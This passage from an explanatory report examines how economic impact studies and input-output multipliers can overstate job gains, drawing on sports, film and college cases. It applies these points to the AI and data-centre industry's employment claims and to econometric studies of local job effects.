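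Regional models also have to estimate how much a project will buy locally. RIMS II does this by comparing an industry's share of regional earnings with its share of national earnings. If the regional share is 60% of the national one, the model assumes that local firms supply 60% of what businesses in the region need from that industry. If the regional share is at least as large as the national one, it assumes that local firms supply all of it. This overstates local purchases when, for example, a warehouse brings in cleaners from another region even though there are plenty nearby. Analysts can avoid the problem by collecting data on what a project actually buys locally. When Bess and Ambargis did the Austin calculation with an illustrative list of local purchases and staff, the estimate fell from 240 jobs to 204.

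All these assumptions become harder to defend as the change gets bigger. To calculate the total contribution of an existing industry, an analyst in effect removes the whole industry from the economy, but an economy without it would have different prices, suppliers and recipes. Bess and Ambargis therefore consider RIMS II multipliers poorly suited to this purpose. They suggest that analysts might do better to look up the industry's own employment and earnings, though they admit this measure is conservative. For data centres, this would mean quoting the roughly one million jobs in the industry itself and leaving out the other 4.5 million in PwC's total.

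### Choices that enlarge the result

An analyst who accepts every assumption behind an impact study can still choose how large its result will be. In 1992 the San Francisco Giants baseball team was considering a move to San Jose. San Francisco's budget director could document a net gain to the city of only $3.1 million from the team. San Jose's mayor, who wanted voters to pay for a stadium, promised that the team would bring in between $50 million and $150 million a year.

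Crompton (1995), in *Economic Impact Analysis of Sports Facilities and Events*, tells this story and lists eleven ways in which analysts misapply the method:

1. They quote the increase in sales when residents care about the increase in income.
2. They treat every calculated job as a new one, even if existing staff just work longer hours.
3. They divide the total income by the direct income, when they should divide it by the money that visitors spent.
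4. They don't define the region properly.
5. They count spending by local residents.
6. They count spending by visitors who would have come anyway.
7. They make up a multiplier or borrow one from somewhere else.
8. They credit public money with all the benefits of a project that it only partly financed.
9. They confuse the multiplier with the number of times that money changes hands.
10. They ignore what else the money could have paid for.
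11. They count benefits and leave out costs.

The fifth, sixth and tenth of these concern substitution, and they can matter more than anything in the matrix. At one event Crompton surveyed, only 30% of the out-of-town visitors had come to the city because of it.

Crompton drew the list from 20 unpublished reports and from earlier research. He got most of the reports through personal contacts, so he did not try to estimate how common each error was. He thought some of the errors were honest misunderstandings and others were deliberate. He believed they spread because a sponsor whose analyst avoids them gets a smaller impact figure than its rivals. He still considered impact analysis a valuable tool when used knowledgeably and honestly. *Uses and abuses of IMPLAN in economic impact studies of tourism events* (Crompton, 2019) later identified 25 ways of abusing IMPLAN, the dominant commercial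 model in the United States.

Several of these choices could enlarge a claim about AI as easily as one about baseball. The simplest is to quote output, which measures sales, rather than value added. In the Austin example, the $10 million in tuition raises output by $21.9 million, value added by $13.0 million and earnings by $7.6 million. All three figures come from the same model, but only value added is comparable with GDP. Hughes noted in Choices that universities sometimes boast of generating $3 of output for every $1 of state funding, which compares other firms' sales with taxpayers' money.

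A study can overstate an event's impact if it counts visitors to one region but measures the impact on a larger one. A study of the 1994 Commonwealth Games in Victoria, a city in British Columbia, seems to have counted people from the rest of the province as visitors, and then measured the impact on the whole province. Those people's spending was new to the city but not to the province.

The third item on Crompton's list helps explain why some industries have such high multipliers. In his example, visitors spend $100, which creates $25 of income directly and another $20 through suppliers and household spending. Dividing the $45 total by the $100 of spending gives a multiplier of 0.45, while dividing it by the $25 of direct income gives 1.8. If the direct income were $5 and the other $20 stayed the same, the community would be worse off, but the multiplier based on direct income would rise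 to 5.

Jobs multipliers work in the same way. If a data centre employs 50 people and supports 200 jobs elsewhere, its multiplier is 5. A factory that employs 500 and supports 300 elsewhere has a multiplier of only 1.6, although it accounts for more than three times as many jobs in total. PwC's national figures imply a ratio of about 5.5. Chervin and Kyle advise officials to be suspicious of any multiplier above 2, but a high jobs ratio can be arithmetically correct for an industry with few workers of its own. It is still a poor guide to what a region gets for its money, and jobs per million dollars of investment or subsidy would be more useful.

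A study can also inflate its result by counting construction jobs as permanent. A project that employs 1,000 builders for two years and 100 permanent staff afterwards provides 100 lasting jobs, not 1,100. The multiplier for the building work may also be too high, because firms that know a project will soon end tend to hire fewer people and buy less locally than the model assumes. Bess and Ambargis recommend separate calculations for building and operating a facility. This matters a great deal for data centres, which cost a lot to build but employ few people once they are running.

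A badly matched industry category can make an impact study's estimate too high or too low. *Industry Aggregation and Assessment of State Economic Development* (Rickman and Wang, 2022) examines film production, which many American states subsidise. Common input-output models put it in the same category as cinemas. In 2017, film production jobs paid an average of $95,652 nationally and cinema jobs paid $14,352, so the two lead to very different amounts of household spending. In most states, cinemas make up most of the category, so its multiplier is too low for a film studio.

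Oklahoma's jobs multiplier for the category was 1.09, while the average in Louisiana and New Mexico, where film production dominates the category, was 2.34. Rickman and Wang checked the higher figure by comparing employment in those two states, which introduced film subsidies in 2002, with employment in 13 states that had none at the time. The subsidised states gained an average of 593 jobs in film production and 683 in related industries, which gives a multiplier of 2.15.

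The check supports the higher multiplier, though not very precisely. Nearly half of the jobs in related industries were in a miscellaneous category of professional services where the statistical evidence was weak, and without them the multiplier would be about 1.6. Rickman and Wang estimated that Oklahoma would get back 12 cents in tax for each dollar of film subsidy using its own multipliers. With the higher multipliers from a better category, the estimate rose to only 26 cents.

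### One film studio, two models

In 2025 Nevada had a chance to see how much depends on the analyst. A bill, SB 220, offered tax credits for a film studio in Las Vegas, with offices, shops and a hotel around it. The consultancy Camoin Associates had estimated the economic effects using a model from the firm Lightcast. Another consultancy, Applied Economics (2025), reviewed the study for the Governor's Office of Economic Development and repeated the calculations with IMPLAN. These are their estimates of the jobs from operating the site:

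| Jobs | Camoin Associates | Applied Economics |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3,972 | 3,981 |
| Indirect | 2,824 | 2,502 |
| Induced | 3,244 | 1,200 |
| Total | 10,040 | 7,684 |

The two consultancies agreed almost exactly on how many people would work at the site and were fairly close on supplier jobs. Most of the gap between their estimates is in jobs that depend on household spending, and much of it comes from different assumptions about pay. Camoin assumed that the 500 people in the creative offices would earn $158,000 on average, while the IMPLAN figure was $73,900. In the model, higher wages lead to more spending in local shops, which supports more jobs. Over 18 years, Camoin's total for labour income was 67% higher.

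Applied Economics did not show that its own wage figures were correct. Lightcast adds current labour-market data to its model, and the two consultancies may have classified the offices under different industries. Both sets of figures are estimates made in advance, so comparing them shows how much two professional forecasts can differ, but not which was more accurate.

Estimates of direct jobs can differ between models too when analysts start from sales. Camoin also forecast growth in aerospace and defence, assuming that Nevada could win government contracts worth 30% of what Utah receives. Only 550 people worked in aerospace manufacturing in Nevada in 2023. From the same $26.8 billion of sales over 13 years, Camoin's model gave an estimate of 7,284 direct jobs and IMPLAN gave 4,090.

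The disagreement about taxes was much larger. Camoin estimated that the state would collect $1.07 for every dollar of film tax credits, and Applied Economics estimated 23 cents. The gap came mainly from assumptions about which sales would be taxed, not from multipliers. Camoin assumed that 40% of the direct sales of every business on the site would be subject to sales tax, including the film studio and a largely educational media lab, which would bring the state $494 million over 18 years. Applied Economics counted sales tax only on construction materials and the sales of shops and similar businesses, and estimated $33 million.

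Half of Camoin's $1.07 came from the aerospace forecast, although aerospace firms would not have received the film credits. Camoin estimated that building and operating the studio and its surroundings would return 39 cents on the dollar to the state, and Applied Economics estimated 9 cents, so neither expected the development itself to repay the credits.

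## What sponsored studies leave out

Even a perfectly measured multiplier can't show how much of an industry's activity is new. If a family spends $100 at a ballpark instead of a bowling alley, an impact study of the ballpark can trace that money to the ballpark's staff and suppliers. But the bowling alley loses $100, and its staff and suppliers lose income too. Crediting the ballpark with the full effect assumes that the family would otherwise not have spent the money.

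Studies that credit an industry with all its activity assume that its workers and capital would otherwise have sat idle. Yglesias complained of the same assumption in the growth figures. Without a counterfactual, these studies miss substitution, where spending, workers or capital move from one activity to another and part of the gain is therefore a transfer.

### Contribution and impact

In *Determining Economic Contributions and Impacts*, Watson, Wilson and colleagues (2007) proposed separate names for two figures that people tend to confuse. They call the gross figure an economic contribution and the net figure an economic impact. The net figure is the activity that a region would probably lose if the industry disappeared.

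A contribution study can count a golfer's $10 lunch across the street from the course, even if the golfer lives in town and would otherwise have eaten at another restaurant there. An impact study, in the strict sense, mostly counts money that comes from outside the region or would otherwise have left it. For example, Colorado's wineries have an impact on the state partly because residents who buy local wine buy less from California.

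A consultant estimated that restoring wild salmon runs in Idaho would be worth $544 million, but an independent review cut the figure to $7 million. Most of the original estimate was spending by anglers, including local people who would probably have gone trout fishing or done something else nearby otherwise. The consultant also counted purchases that anglers probably made outside the study area, so substitution explains only part of the gap.

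A study's label is a poor guide to which figure it contains. Watson and colleagues think analysts very often call a contribution an "impact". The company behind the IMPLAN model uses "impact" differently again. In its *Economic Contribution and Export Base* (2026), an impact analysis can count a new firm's entire output as its direct effect, without subtracting sales the firm takes from its neighbours.

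### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Suppose customers spend $100 million a year on an industry's products, and the local multiplier is 1.5. The gross figure is $150 million. Without the industry, they would have spent $70 million of that money at other local firms. If those firms have the same multiplier, that spending would have generated $105 million, so the net figure is $45 million.

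In general,

net effect = S × m − D × n

where S is spending on the industry, m is its multiplier, D is the spending that other local firms lose, and n is their multiplier. The result depends a good deal on n:

| Multiplier of the firms that lose sales (n) | Gross figure | Net figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $150 million | $66 million |
| 1.5 | $150 million | $45 million |
| 1.8 | $150 million | $24 million |
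| 2.2 | $150 million | −$4 million |

An industry's impact can be negative even though its contribution is always positive. In the last row, the region would have more local sales without the industry. Watson and colleagues describe a hypothetical case like this, in which a renovated ballpark takes customers from bowling alleys that buy more of their supplies locally.

The formula covers only customers' money. In *The economic impact of colleges and universities*, Siegfried, Sanderson and McHenry show how a similar problem can arise with workers. They imagine a university that creates 1,500 jobs but attracts 1,800 workers to the area, because some new staff bring family members who also want jobs. The university can truthfully advertise 1,500 new jobs, even though existing residents face 300 more competitors for the area's other jobs. In a slump, less would be subtracted for workers, because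 more of the people an industry hires would otherwise be unemployed.

Gross figures for different industries also overlap. The two-industry region used earlier to calculate multipliers has 1,000 jobs, 500 in each industry. Multiplying each industry's jobs by its Type I multiplier gives 800 jobs for services and about 730 for manufacturing, roughly 530 more in total than the region has. The excess comes from counting people once as employees of their own firms and again as suppliers to others. Builders, electricity companies and restaurants could likewise claim some of the 4.5 million outside jobs that PwC links to data centres.

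More careful methods avoid the overlap, but they lose their point if every industry uses them. IMPLAN's *ICA*, a guide to contribution analysis, concedes that analysing every industry at once would show only their direct output, though it defends the method for smaller groups of industries. The economist Michael Rushton argues in *Why it's time to completely, totally, finally give up on economic impact* (2016) that neither an industry's share of GDP nor its links to suppliers can justify public support, because every other industry could make the same case.

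### Sports venues

Stadiums and arenas provide the longest record of economic promises that researchers have been able to check. According to Siegfried and Zimbalist's *The Economics of Sports Facilities and Their Communities* (2000), American teams and governments built or planned 95 major projects between 1990 and 1999. The projects cost more than $21.7 billion, and the public paid for nearly two thirds. Team owners said the venues would boost local economies, but Siegfried and Zimbalist concluded that both economic reasoning and the evidence suggest the opposite.

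Coates and Humphreys carried out one of the main tests in 1999, looking at how income per person varied with the presence of teams in every city that had ever had a professional baseball, basketball or football team. *Growth Effects of Sports Franchises, Stadiums, and Arenas* (Coates 2015) reports that teams had no significant effect on income growth, and that cities with teams tended to have lower incomes than the model would otherwise predict. The second result is a correlation, so it is better evidence that teams fail to make a city richer than that they make it poorer.

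Other researchers mostly agreed. Coates and Humphreys (2008) reviewed the literature in *Do Economists Reach a Conclusion on Subsidies for Sports Franchises* and found that economists very consistently rejected growth and jobs as justifications for the subsidies. Bradbury, Coates and Humphreys (2023) reached much the same conclusion after another 15 years of research. By then, governments had committed $35 billion to new venues since 1970.

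Advocates of stadiums can fairly point out that a sports team is a small business, so data on a whole city's income could easily fail to show a modest gain from one. The average professional basketball team took in about $130 million in 2011–12, which Zimbalist, in *Sports facilities and economic development*, puts at less than 0.03% of New York City's disposable income. These studies are good evidence against the idea that a stadium transforms a city's economy, but they can't show that its effect is exactly zero.

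Smaller places make a better test because a successful team should affect their economies more. Baade, Baumann and Matheson examined college football from 1970 to 2004, in research that The Journalist's Resource summarises. Across 63 metropolitan areas, neither the number of home games nor the team's success had a discernible effect on employment or income. In 42 smaller college towns, winning seasons were associated with slower growth in income per person.

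Researchers have found new business close to some venues. Abbiasov and Sedov (2023) estimated that 100 visits to a baseball stadium lead to about 29 visits to nearby hotels, bars and restaurants and about six to local shops, according to *Expert Research on Stadium Subsidies*, a document submitted to the Oregon legislature. Football stadiums had similar effects, but basketball and hockey arenas had no significant ones. Even if restaurants beside a stadium are busy, the city as a whole may gain little or nothing, since many of their customers might have eaten in another neighbourhood. A council might still want to move that spending into a run-down district, which Watson and colleagues consider a legitimate reason to support a stadium.

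### Film subsidies

A state that subsidizes film production can end up paying for filming it would have got anyway. Rickman and Wang point out in *Lights, Camera, What Action?* that impact studies commonly assume none of the filming would have taken place without the subsidy. If half of it would have taken place anyway, the state is subsidizing all of the filming but gaining only from the half that the subsidy attracted.

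The public-policy scholar Michael Thom compared all 50 states from 1998 to 2013 in *Lights, Camera, but No Action?*. He found that subsidies didn't increase the film industry's share of a state's economy or its concentration in the state. Tax credits that companies could sell to other taxpayers had a small, lasting effect on film employment. Credits that the state paid out in cash temporarily raised wages but didn't raise employment.

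Oxford Economics' *Lights, Camera, but No Action?* (2017), a review that borrowed the title of Thom's study, raised serious objections to it. Thom's industry category included cinemas and music distribution, and its annual growth was almost uncorrelated with that of the narrower film and video category. This problem is much like the one that distorted Oklahoma's film multiplier. Thom also tested separately whether a credit existed and how long it had been running, so he could have missed their combined effect. Oxford Economics sells impact studies and has an interest in the argument, but its objections could still be right.

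Thom later studied the five states that spent the most on film subsidies. He found small employment gains in Georgia and Massachusetts, where falling wages offset them, and none in New York, Louisiana or Connecticut. He told USC, his university, that the study "should put to rest any notion" that the subsidies work in some states but not others. That claim seems a little strong because two of the five states gained jobs.

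The evidence on state budgets is firmer and doesn't depend on Thom's industry category. In *The False Promise of Film Incentives*, Thom (2026) reports that all 28 assessments he collected from independent government agencies in 23 states found that the subsidies cost more than they brought back in tax. In the ten states he lists individually, the return ranged from 6 to 43 cents on the dollar. These figures test the promise that the subsidies pay for themselves, but they don't directly test the job forecasts, because a state could lose money on a subsidy and still gain jobs.

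### Colleges

Researchers can rarely check a college's impact study against what happened, because colleges seldom open or close and most grow slowly. Siegfried and colleagues instead compared 138 of these studies with one another. The studies had appeared since 1992 and covered 241 institutions.

Estimates of colleges' economic impact varied far more than the colleges did. In 98 studies, the multiplier for jobs ranged from 1.03 to 8.44. Loyola University Chicago and Northwestern University are similar in size and only a few miles apart, but Loyola claimed an impact of $1.42 billion in 2006 dollars and Northwestern claimed $145 million. This variation shows that the method is unreliable, but not which university's estimate was more accurate.

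Many colleges also divided their total impact by the money they got from the state. In 67 studies, the claimed return on a dollar of public money ranged from $1.84 to $26. Suppose a college has a total impact of $200 million and a budget of $100 million, including $10 million from the state. It can claim $20 for every state dollar. If the state halves its support and donors make up the difference, the claim doubles to $40, although the college is doing nothing new.

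Siegfried and colleagues also criticize most of the studies for implicitly comparing the college with no college at all, when the decision is usually about a small change. A university that wants permission for a new residence hall should estimate the effect of the extra students who will live there. The same applies to a safety requirement on AI companies, since the total number of jobs linked to the industry would be relevant only to a law that abolished the industry.

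### Does it matter who pays?

Paid studies seem to find larger effects, at least for sports and film. Coates and Humphreys noted that academic economists and consultants have each reached a clear but opposite consensus about stadiums, with the consultants expecting sizeable gains in jobs, income and taxes. A university evaluation of Georgia's film subsidy found that the Motion Picture Association, the trade body of the big studios, had funded the only documented reports of a positive return for taxpayers. Thom also cites a study that New York's film office paid Ernst & Young to write in 2009, which estimated a return of 90%.

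Sponsors don't always get a favorable result. Michigan's film office commissioned a study in 2014 that put the return on its own subsidy at −62%.

It is much harder to say how much of the difference is due to sponsorship. Consultants usually forecast with input-output models, while academics usually measure what happened afterwards, so the two groups differ in method and timing as well as in who pays them. An independent economist who used the same model and assumed no substitution would also get a large number. Isolating the sponsor's effect would require sponsored and independent analysts to study the same projects with the same methods, and none of the comparisons above does that.

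A sponsor can also get a large figure without anyone being dishonest. Suppose four consultants honestly estimate an industry's net effect at $25 million, $40 million, $50 million and $65 million. The average is $45 million. A trade association that knows their previous work can hire the fourth, or it can commission all four and publish only the highest estimate. It can also commission a contribution study instead of an impact study. Watson and colleagues say supporters of stadiums and big events consistently prefer contribution studies because the numbers are larger.

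This kind of selection is plausible, but there is little evidence of how much it matters. When a sponsor shelves a disappointing study, outsiders usually never hear of it, so they can't count how often this happens. Crompton argued in 2006 that most impact studies are commissioned to legitimise a political position, but he chose his examples to illustrate abuses, so they can't establish how common the abuses are. Sanders, another critic, reviewed studies of proposed convention centres in more than 30 cities and found some of the same positive findings repeated word for word in different cities. The repetition is strong evidence of careless work, but the cause could be consultants saving time as well as pressure from sponsors.

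The critics have affiliations too. The Mackinac Center published Thom's 2026 summary and the Mercatus Center published Coates's 2015 paper. Both organisations favour free markets and tend to dislike subsidies. Readers can judge a study better by checking whether it subtracts what would have happened anyway than by looking up who paid for it.

Sponsors may get little for their money. After twenty years in cultural economics, Rushton had never seen solid evidence that impact studies persuade legislators to support the arts.

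### What a gross figure is good for

A contribution study can accurately describe how large an industry is, which suppliers depend on it and how its money moves through a region. Watson and colleagues call this a "just the facts" analysis and do not object to it when it is labeled correctly. Such a study is also useful for thinking about sudden shocks. If an industry collapsed within a month, its workers and suppliers would need time to find other work, so the early losses might be closer to the gross figure than to the net one.

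Sponsored studies can also leave out benefits that would help the sponsor's case, because neither a contribution nor an impact measures how much better off people are. A national forest in Colorado with free trails and little logging generates hardly any sales, so its contribution is tiny, but hikers may value it enormously. Siegfried and Zimbalist make a similar point about sport. Some fans would pay far more than the ticket price, and people who never attend a game may still enjoy following the local team or living in a "major league" city. These benefits could justify a subsidy even if a stadium created no jobs.

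Colleges have an even better claim, because their main product is education. Siegfried and colleagues cite research by Moretti, who estimated that a one-percentage-point rise in the share of college graduates in a local workforce raises the wages of people who didn't finish high school by 1.9%. Other economists found little evidence of such spillovers. A college also may not add many graduates to the local workforce, since many of its students leave and, without the college, other graduates would have moved in to take the jobs.

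AI's benefits to users might well be larger than anything in a study of data-centre jobs. For example, a multiplier doesn't measure the two hours a day that a doctor saves on paperwork. These omitted benefits are worth estimating, but they don't make a gross jobs figure any more accurate, and they count against a particular rule only if the rule would take them away.

### Industries that sell to outsiders

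An AI company could reasonably object to being compared with a ballpark. Ballparks get much of their money from people who live nearby, while AI companies sell across the country and abroad. *The Local Economic Impact of "Eds & Meds"* (Bartik and Erickcek, 2008) makes the equivalent argument for universities and hospitals, which can bring new money into a region through students, patients and visitors from elsewhere.

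This argument is strong for a single county. If all of a data centre's customers live elsewhere, their spending takes nothing from local shops, so D in the formula is zero for that money. But the county gains only from what the company spends there. Suppose the data centre earns $100 million and spends $20 million of it on local wages, taxes and supplies. With a multiplier of 1.5, the county gains $30 million, not the $150 million found by applying the multiplier to all the revenue.

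The argument gets weaker as the area gets larger, because less of the spending is new to it. Siegfried and colleagues give the example of the University of Colorado in Boulder. Almost all its students' spending is new to Boulder, which has no other traditional college, but much less of it is new to the state, because many of the students would otherwise have gone to another college in Colorado. Similarly, an AI subscription sold to someone in Ohio brings no outside money into the United States, wherever the data centre is. Sales to foreigners do, and sales to Americans who would otherwise have bought from a foreign company keep money in the country. Companies cite national totals when they argue against federal regulation, and those are the totals from which the most needs to be subtracted.

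A single firm that estimates its economic contribution has to subtract the business it takes from competitors, but a trade association for data centres doesn't need to subtract the business that its members take from each other. Similarly, Harvard can't take credit for students who would otherwise have gone to another university in Boston, but the city's eight research universities together can fairly claim to attract students to Boston.

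Selling to customers outside the state hasn't made forecasts reliable in other industries. Films sell far beyond the states that subsidise them, yet the subsidies returned little. In 1992 South Carolina offered BMW more than $120 million in incentives to build a car factory, and sponsored an impact study that assumed 21 suppliers would follow. Connaughton and Madsen later found no support for that assumption and concluded that the study had overestimated the effect on the state's economy. The factory did sell to customers elsewhere, but the study was wrong about how much of the supply chain would move to South Carolina. A forecast for a data centre could make the same mistake, because the most expensive equipment usually comes from far away.

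The AI industry is also much larger than a sports team, so its effects should be easier to detect. But it needs so many builders and so much electricity and capital that it is more likely than a team to take them from other businesses. AI may also make the businesses that use it more productive, which a stadium can't do. Higher productivity would raise national income even if every dollar Americans spent on AI came out of another industry's sales. Measuring that gain requires data on AI's customers, which an impact study of the industry's own spending doesn't include.

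## Data-centre jobs: industry figures and measured effects

The AI industry's most detailed job claims are about data centres. The Data Center Coalition's figure of 5.5 million jobs is a national total for 2024. Several teams of economists have measured how local employment changed where companies built data centres, and most found gains, some of them small.

### What the 5.5 million jobs are

The total comes from PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2026). PwC's input-output analysis divides it as follows:

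| Jobs | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1,004,780 | 1,005,080 | +300 |
| Indirect and induced, from operations | 2,609,390 | 2,778,900 | +169,510 |
| Indirect and induced, from capital spending | 1,100,110 | 1,711,120 | +611,010 |
| Total | 4,714,280 | 5,495,100 | +780,820 |

The total rose by 17%, although the industry added only 300 jobs. Nearly four fifths of the increase came from capital spending on buildings and equipment such as servers. PwC treats this spending as purchases from suppliers, so it counts the job of an electrician who wires a new data centre as indirect.

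The jobs multiplier rose from 4.7 in 2023 to 5.5 in 2024 because companies were building more, and that building work is attributed in the calculation to the people who already worked in the industry. If capital spending fell by half and nothing else changed, the multiplier would drop to 4.6. PwC also gives a multiplier without capital spending, 3.8, which is a better guide to a data centre that has already opened. At 3.8, a data centre with 100 permanent staff would support 280 other jobs instead of 450, and many of the 280 would be elsewhere in the country.

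The industry in PwC's study is much broader than AI. It covers computing, storage, networking and hosting for any purpose, so it includes people who keep an online shop's website running. It also extends beyond the staff of data-centre buildings. Food & Water Watch, a campaign group that opposes the industry's expansion, estimates that as few as 23,000 people held a permanent data-centre job in 2024. It assumed that data centres everywhere employ as many people per megawatt as those in Virginia. PwC's direct count is more than 40 times as high. An engineer who manages cloud servers from an office in another city might well be counted in the industry, but the county that hosts the servers wouldn't gain that job.

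State totals need similar care. PwC links 6,680 jobs in Wyoming to data centres in 2024, but 2,850 of them depend on data centres in other states. A Wyoming law on construction or local operations wouldn't govern those data centres. Estimates for the same state also differ widely. PwC's previous edition linked 147,300 jobs in Virginia to data centres in 2023. The state legislature's audit commission put the number at nearly 74,000 a year, including construction and ripple effects, according to *Data Centers*, a page from the construction trade association AGC.

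### Two editions of the same study

PwC changed its definition of the industry between editions. In PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2025), the industry was a single official category for hosting and data processing. The 2026 edition adds similar services from firms in neighbouring categories, such as IT services. Both editions have figures for 2023:

| Jobs in 2023 | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
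|---|---|---|
| Direct | 603,900 | 1,004,780 |
| Indirect and induced, from operations | 3,454,600 | 2,609,390 |
| Indirect and induced, from capital spending | 619,760 | 1,100,110 |
| Total | 4,678,260 | 4,714,280 |
| Multiplier | 7.7 | 4.7 |
| Multiplier without capital spending | 6.7 | 3.6 |

The totals differ by less than 1%, which makes the estimate look more robust than it is, because large changes in its components happened to offset each other. Direct jobs rose by about 401,000 and jobs from capital spending by 480,000, while the other jobs from operations fell by 845,000.

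Some of the fall probably reflects the new definition, because a firm that used to count as a supplier may now count as part of the industry. But PwC also used newer data in the IMPLAN model and new estimates of capital spending. The Census Bureau had not yet published the industry's capital spending for 2023 or 2024, so PwC started from a research firm's estimate of what the largest cloud companies spend worldwide and assigned part of it to the United States. PwC doesn't show how much each change contributed.

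The wider definition would reduce the multiplier even if the total stayed the same, because the total is divided by a larger number of direct jobs. Combining figures from the two editions therefore gives misleading results. Applying the old multiplier of 7.7 to the new count of direct jobs would give 7.8 million jobs for 2023, which is 3 million more than either edition found. Comparing the old count of direct jobs for 2023 with the new one for 2024 would suggest that the industry grew by two thirds in a year, although PwC's consistent series shows almost no growth.

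### PwC's cautions and how others use its figures

PwC states that its results describe activity the industry supports, "not activity newly created or guaranteed in future periods", and acknowledges that its model ignores price changes, shortages and substitution. It therefore correctly labels its estimate a gross contribution. The study also leaves out the benefits to people and businesses that use data centres, which understates the industry's value.

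Other organisations tend to omit the cautions when they repeat the figures. NetChoice (2026), the trade association that opposed New York's moratorium, writes that the industry directly employs more than a million Americans to build and run the internet's infrastructure, but PwC's direct count excludes construction. Slides from IMPLAN, the company whose model PwC used, describe the 4.7 million jobs in 2023 as "tied to data center construction", but PwC attributes between 0.6 million and 1.1 million of them to capital spending, depending on the edition.

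### The American Edge forecast

The American Edge Project, working with TECNA, an association of regional technology councils, published a forecast of similar size in December 2025. TECNA's press release, *AI is Fueling Jobs, Investment, and Growth Across All 50 States*, predicts 5.4 million jobs from 2,788 data centres that companies are building or have announced, and calls for a temporary pause on state "over-regulation" of AI. Axios' *America's data center growth hot spots, mapped* (2025) describes the American Edge Project as a pro-tech advocacy group, and CBS News' *Data center frenzy is spurring a jobs boomlet for blue-collar workers* reports that Meta formed it.

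American Edge's total is close to PwC's 5.5 million, but the two figures don't support each other, because PwC estimated the jobs linked to an existing industry in one year, while American Edge predicted jobs from data centres that mostly don't exist yet. According to CBS News, 4.7 million of the predicted jobs are temporary construction jobs and about 697,000 are permanent. Permanent jobs are therefore 13% of the total.

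Spread over 2,788 data centres, the permanent jobs come to 250 each. That is high if all the jobs are at the data centres. *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, by the economists Bahar and Wright (2026), reports that hyperscale data centres, the campuses that large technology companies build for their own cloud and AI services, typically employ 50 to 200 operations staff on site. Meta's campus in Sarpy County, Nebraska, has created more than 300 operations jobs, but it involved an investment of more than $2.5 billion, according to a caption in a magazine excerpt from Bahar and Wright. An average of 250 would be more plausible if it included jobs at suppliers. The average also assumes that companies finish everything they have announced.

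The temporary jobs are harder to interpret because a forecast can count the same worker several times. If a crew of 1,000 spends a year on each of five sites, the sites provide 5,000 temporary jobs but employ only 1,000 people. *Data center investment could create half a million jobs, report says* (Chalfant, 2025) describes another forecast, commissioned by the ALFA Institute, a technology policy organisation led by the former House Speaker Kevin McCarthy. The forecast predicted 500,000 direct and indirect jobs from $100 billion of construction over five years. If each job lasted one year, about 100,000 people would be at work at any time.

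By January, the prediction was worded as if it were already coming true. American Edge Project (2026) announced a scorecard for state policymakers and said that the AI surge was "creating more than five million jobs". It did not mention in that sentence that most of the jobs would be temporary or that many of the data centres were still only planned.

### What happened where data centres opened

To measure a data centre's effect on employment, economists must estimate how employment would have changed without it. Companies look for land, electricity and fibre-optic connections, and they often choose places that are already growing. In Bahar and Wright's sample, employment in the counties that later got a large data centre grew by 13.6% from 2003 to 2007, compared with 7.8% in other counties. An economist who simply compared the two groups of counties would attribute to the data centres growth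 that had begun before they arrived.

Bahar and Wright's working paper of May 2026 covers 93 counties that got their first large data centre between 2008 and 2024. A standard regression that doesn't correct for the earlier growth suggests that private employment rose by 15%. They then used synthetic control. For each county, they combined other counties into a weighted average whose employment had followed nearly the same path before the data centre opened. That average, which might be 60% one county and 40% another, served as the estimate of what would have happened without the data centre.

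This method reduced the estimated effect by roughly two thirds, to between 4% and 5% after six years, or about 4,400 jobs in the median county. That is still a lot of jobs for facilities that employ so few people, and other results in the paper give reason for doubt. Counties with one large data centre gained 5.8%, while counties with several gained only 2.5%. Bahar and Wright also used the location of high-voltage substations to predict where data centres would grow. Those locations also predicted growth in manufacturing and finance, which data centres should hardly affect. Bahar and Wright concede that this test doesn't isolate the effect of data centres, and they don't rely on it for their main result. It still suggests that places suited to data centres may grow for other reasons.

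The updated summary from Brookings, which revises the working paper's findings, compares places that got a data centre with places where companies cancelled one. This comparison is more convincing because developers had found both kinds of place attractive. Over the first decade, employment rose by 56% in data processing and 43% in telecommunications, which amounts to roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. Wages didn't change, whereas the working paper had found a rise of about 3%.

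The earlier figure of 4,400 jobs covered all private employment, including builders and shop staff, so the 100 to 200 jobs don't directly replace it. The updated summary gives no figure for total employment. The nearest equivalent in the working paper is a gain of about 500 jobs in the information sector, which includes data processing and telecommunications. In the magazine excerpt, Bahar and Wright had described that result as the least settled of their findings. Their follow-up note, *What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers?* (Bahar and Wright, 2026), traced most of the gain to a miscellaneous category of other information services.

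The comparison with cancelled projects is also imperfect, because there were only 52 of them and companies may have cancelled for reasons connected with the local economy. The comparison would make data centres look better than they are if companies pulled out of places that had started to decline, and worse if they gave up on thriving suburbs where residents objected.

Yue and Zeng (2026), in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities and rural economies barely feel*, tracked counties before and after their first data centre opened and compared them with similar counties that had none. Local employment rose by about 0.9% in the first three years and by roughly 3.5% in the longer term. Metropolitan counties gained about 4.1%, while less populous counties gained a negligible amount. *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?*, an account of the research by Yue's university, Georgia Tech, explains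 that rural data centres often have fewer than 100 permanent staff and bring in many specialised services from outside the county. A city is more likely to have the electricians and engineers that a data centre needs.

The least favourable findings on jobs come from Texas. Hicks's *Data Centers and Local Job Creation* covers the state's 254 counties from 2000 to 2024 and compares changes in employment after data centres opened with changes in counties that had none. Hicks found no statistically significant effect on jobs in the information sector. Each opening added about 195 jobs in non-residential building construction, but he found no significant increase in total construction employment, perhaps because builders had moved from other kinds of work.

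Hicks concludes that data centres have no net effect on employment, but his evidence does not rule out an effect too small to detect in noisy data. His best estimate for data processing was a gain of 153 jobs per data centre, with a wide margin of error. This is within the range of 100 to 200 jobs that Bahar and Wright later reported for a typical county, so the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

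### Using the worldwide boom to predict local growth

Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* that Yue and Zeng's comparison may be unreliable because companies choose counties they expect to do well. To avoid this problem, they looked for data-centre growth that was unrelated to a county's recent prospects.

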